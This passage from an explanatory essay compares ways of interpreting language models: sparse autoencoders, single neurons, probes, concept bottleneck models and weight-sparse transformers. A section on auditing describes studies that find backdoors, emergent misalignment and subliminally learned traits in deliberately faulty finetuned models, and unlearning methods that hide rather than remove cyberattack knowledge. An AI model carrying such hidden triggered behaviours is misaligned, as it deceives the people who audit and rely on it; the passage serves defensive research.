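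The researchers trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 directions each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and used two existing autoencoders for a Gemma model. To test whether a smaller autoencoder was complete, they added a direction from a larger one and measured the error in the rebuilt activations. If the error falls, the new direction carries information the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it rises, the smaller autoencoder already had a similar direction, and the rebuilt activations now include that information twice.

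The dictionary with 1,536 directions has one for the phrase "make sure". No direction in the 768-direction dictionary has a cosine similarity to it above about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 on text that doesn't activate this direction to 3.29 on text that does, while the larger one's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Of the 1,536 directions, 657 have no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. The average error also fell with each increase in size tested, from 2.72 with 768 directions to 1.14 with 98,304, so there was no sign of a size at which the dictionary was complete.

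An incomplete list would be a minor problem if larger dictionaries only added entries. But they also merge them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and an autoencoder has a direction for each. A blue square then activates two directions. If these have length 1, are at right angles and are both active at strength 1, their total strength is 2. A larger autoencoder can have nine directions, one for each combination, including

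(blue + square) / √2.

This single direction, at a strength of √2 (about 1.41), rebuilds exactly the same activations. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the nine combinations if there is room for them, even if the network processes colour and shape separately.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152-direction dictionary. It had 2,304 directions and used about four to rebuild each original direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the correct description of the whole from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

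The parts account for only 55% of the variation among the original directions, so they may leave out some of what "Einstein" represents. The list of parts also depends on the size of the second autoencoder, which the researchers had to choose too. They don't present these parts as canonical, and they advise choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. That is reasonable advice for someone who needs a tool, but in giving it they concede the third premise with respect to size.

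### The same dictionary trained twice

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary deliberately, but the random starting weights also matter, and few people have any reason to prefer one set to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and varied only the starting weights.

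Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity. They did this twice, first comparing the vectors that determine when features are active and then the vectors that features add to the rebuilt activations. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. Only 30% of features matched between two runs that used a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

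Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of feature activations agreed with one another more than those that cap the number of active features. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries.

Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to recognise activating text. Its partner in the other run responds to fragments of words, and the two have a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the model has no direction for such citations.

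A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), makes this less worrying. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a match, meaning a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

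They then switched off features of both kinds. Removing stable features did much more damage to the rebuilt activations and to the model's predictions, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. The unstable features were also more often about spelling. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones.

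Unstable features from different runs also lie in much the same region of activation space. Two runs can agree about a region and still disagree about every feature in it, as in this example with three dimensions:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) |
| Feature 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |

Each set has three perpendicular directions and can describe any point in the space exactly. But the highest similarity between a feature in one run and a feature in the other is 2/3, so no pair counts as a match.

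The seed therefore seems to matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure, at least for the features that contribute most. Some of the difference may come from Gerasimov and colleagues' smaller dictionary, which has an eighth as many features as the one for Llama. They also partly remedied the instability by pooling the features from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and rebuilt activations about as well as ordinary ones. Pooling doesn't help with choosing a dictionary's size, because more runs can't determine whether "Einstein" should be one entry or six.

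### What later layers read

The second premise is open to the objection that later layers never read a neuron by itself. A later neuron compares its key k with the residual stream, and the stream contains the sum of everything that earlier neurons added. If earlier neuron i has activation aᵢ and value vector vᵢ, the earlier neurons together contribute

a₁(v₁ · k) + a₂(v₂ · k) + … + aₘ(vₘ · k)

to the match. Suppose only two of them matter and v₁ · k = v₂ · k = 1. Activations of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then all contribute 2, and the later neuron can't tell them apart. What it uses is the sum, which is a direction in the space of earlier neurons.

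This is a good objection to explanations that mention only neurons. It is a weaker argument for probes or dictionaries, because the weights in this sum are already in the network. A researcher can calculate vᵢ · k without collecting labelled examples or training anything. So the first premise supports using neurons together with the directions that later neurons read, and a probe's direction might not resemble any of those.

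More seriously, the premise covers only MLP neurons, while a transformer also has attention and a residual stream with no privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues trace influence from one neuron to another, they treat the attention pattern for that input as fixed. The resulting circuit can show which neurons pass information along, but not why the model attended to one word rather than another.

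### The choices that remain

An autoencoder learns its dictionary without human labels, so it is less likely than a probe to impose human categories. But its preference for few active directions is still an outside choice, even if it has nothing to do with human language.

If the superposition hypothesis is right about a layer, its neurons mix features that the network keeps apart in other ways. A sparse dictionary might recover those features, and it would then describe the network's own representations better than the neurons do, despite the extra choices involved in building it. The case for interpreting single neurons is therefore only as strong as the case that they are not arbitrary mixtures of features.

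Arora and colleagues add that dictionaries leave something out. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations h only approximately, so

h = (sum of the active features) + error,

and the error has no description. In their comparison, they allowed the error to be part of a circuit if it influenced the answer enough, which is fair to the autoencoder but leaves an unexplained part in the explanation. A full list of neurons has no such error. However, nobody reads the full list, and a researcher who keeps 200 neurons and averages the others has left something out too.

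People, or language models trained on human writing, still choose the names. Half of the neurons that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined got very different labels when the collection of photographs changed. Researchers must also choose a method for identifying which neurons matter, and in Arora and colleagues' comparison that choice determined whether dictionary features had an advantage over neurons.

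The conclusion is therefore right about what carries representations, but it does little to establish what is represented. Researchers who study the same model's neurons are at least studying the same objects, so they can check each other's labels for, say, neuron 2,760 in layer 28. If they use different dictionaries, they may have no features in common whose labels they could compare.

### Neurons, probes and dictionaries compared

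For a model that already exists, the three approaches have different costs:

| | Neurons | Probe directions | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside choices | Text used for labelling; method for finding important neurons | Concept, examples and layer | Size, objective, random seed and training text; text used for labelling |
| Extra training | None | A small classifier for each concept | A large second network, usually for each layer |
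| Coverage | All of the MLP's output, but not attention | Only concepts that someone thinks to ask about | Most of a layer's activity, with some error left over |
| Ease of naming | Often easy for strong activations, harder for weak ones | The name comes first, but may not fit | Often easy, especially for narrow concepts |

Complete coverage requires reading many neurons. In tests by inneratom-ai, keeping the largest Gemma 3 model's predictions nearly unchanged took 286,000 neurons for a single token. A dictionary usually represents a layer with 32 to 150 active features per token, which leaves less to read but introduces some error at each layer.

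Probes are often the best choice for someone with one question and plenty of labelled examples, even though they look worst on coverage. For example, a bank that wants to detect one kind of fraud doesn't need an account of everything else the model represents. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that methods trained on labels often outperform dictionaries on practical tasks.

### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

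In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work without any extra training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions, and a reading of the vector each one adds to the residual stream.

A neuron can work as a detector because its activation already gives every token a score. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when a harm is too new for anyone to have collected examples of it.

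To steer a model with a neuron, a researcher adds a multiple of its value vector v to the stream,

x′ = x + cv,

whether or not the input would have activated the neuron. Here the neurons did about as well as trained methods. This result is more impressive than the one on detection, since the trained methods had the benefit of data about the behaviour in question. It is also evidence that at least some labels are right about what a neuron does to the output, and not just about when it is active.

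Shone and Dunlap also looked for hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately made faulty through finetuning, or further training. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. Still others had picked up a trait through subliminal learning. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They found neurons behind the trained behaviours and used them to build methods that help auditors find such behaviours from the weights.

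Neurons are convenient for comparing a model before and after finetuning because finetuning starts from the original weights, so each neuron has an obvious counterpart. Shone and Dunlap report that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had, so old labels remain useful. A researcher using dictionaries has to train a new one for the finetuned model and match up the features, or trust that the old dictionary still fits.

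This kind of audit can also start from what changed and name it afterwards, so it is less limited by the auditor's vocabulary than a search for a neuron labelled "deception". But it requires access to the original model, and the faults came from short, deliberate training. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might not stand out so clearly.

In another case study, Shone and Dunlap examined published models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone might be able to recover it. A test that only counted wrong answers would not reveal the difference. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism behind the more general methods to a backdoor.

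### Unusual inputs

In the forum post about datasets, testingthewaters objects that labels drawn from ordinary text may fail on the inputs that matter for safety. Elhage and colleagues originally justified this kind of research partly by the hope of explaining, and even anticipating, unexpected harmful behaviour, but a label that works only on familiar text can't do this. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, patterns learned from the prompt, attempts to get around safeguards, system prompts, and the documents that companies use to shape a model's character.

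A label that fits a neuron on all ordinary text could still fail on unusual input. Suppose a neuron has key (1, 1), and on ordinary text the first entry of the stream is high for mentions of Colorado while the second is always near zero. The neuron then seems to detect Colorado. But if a strange token sets the stream to (0, 3), the match is 3 and the neuron is strongly active, although the text has nothing to do with Colorado.

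However, the neuron still adds the same value vector, so a description of its output is less likely to fail than a description of its inputs. This is an advantage of Shone and Dunlap's approach, although later layers might use the vector differently in an unusual context. Their results on finetuned models also partly address the objection, since a backdoor's trigger is meant to be rare in ordinary text. But the results don't show that the labels would stay accurate on gibberish or on patterns learned from a prompt.

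Probes and dictionaries face the same problem, because researchers also train them on particular text. Unfamiliar inputs may also activate directions that a dictionary never learned, which increases the part it leaves unexplained. The objection is therefore a reason to test neurons, probes and dictionaries on unfamiliar inputs, not to prefer dictionaries to neurons.

### Concept bottleneck models

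Instead of searching a finished network for readable units, engineers can build a network to have them. In a concept bottleneck model, a name that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one layer has a unit for each concept on a list that people write in advance. The first part of the network, g, predicts the concepts from the input x, and the second part, f, uses only those predictions to produce the answer:

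c = g(x), y = f(c).

For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the answer would be the severity of arthritis. Training can reward both parts at once by minimising

error in the answer + λ × (total error in the concepts),

where a larger λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that unit, and the answer will change accordingly. This makes the units useful in a way that a label added later may not be.

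The drawbacks come from fixing the concepts in advance. Someone has to label the training examples for each concept, and if two bird species differ only in their song, a list of visible features won't separate them. A network with such a layer also can't explicitly use a category its designers never thought of. The worry that human names impose human categories is strongest here, although imposing them is the purpose of the design.

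Even then, a unit may carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the bone spur unit outputs 0.8 for some patients with spurs and 0.9 for others, depending on an unrelated pattern in the bone. A reader would take both values to mean "yes", but the second part of the network can use the difference. Rounding every output to 0 or 1 would remove this information and probably make the network somewhat less accurate.

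A general-purpose language model would need a list of concepts for almost everything people write about, so this approach is better suited to narrow tasks with established vocabularies, such as medical grading.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach limits the model's connections without specifying the concepts in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many entries. It also reduces the problem of later neurons reading large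 sums.

The models learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performs well when everything else stays at its average activation. When sparse and ordinary models predicted code equally well overall, the circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections.

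The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines the closing mark. Both neurons have short, accurate names in this task, even though people had no list of concepts to impose on them.

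Another circuit closes lists of numbers with either one square bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high. With made-up numbers, a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them.

An average is a poor way to count, and the researchers used this weakness to predict mistakes. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should treat the list as flat. The model did make this mistake on long lists. It also closed a flat list twice after a code comment that contained an extra opening bracket, which also follows from the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too, which is some evidence that they count in the same way.

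This is the kind of prediction about unusual inputs that testingthewaters asks for. But it came from an explanation of how the parts work together, and a correct label for each unit would not have been enough. It also took a lot of work. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Their description of the bracket circuit leaves out 48 neurons and 11 attention channels, which have 1,217 connections to the rest of the model.

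Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits easier to read but makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its circuits and its predictions. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of times as many.

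In the more complex tasks, some units also remained polysemantic, and concepts were still spread over several of them, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network. Leavitt and Morcos had found that rewarding units in image classifiers for responding to a single class lowered accuracy, but that result has a different cause, because a penalty on connections doesn't require units to match any particular class.

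Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They suggest using sparse models to study mechanisms that larger models may share, or training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. But each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so explaining an existing model this way still depends on training a second network.
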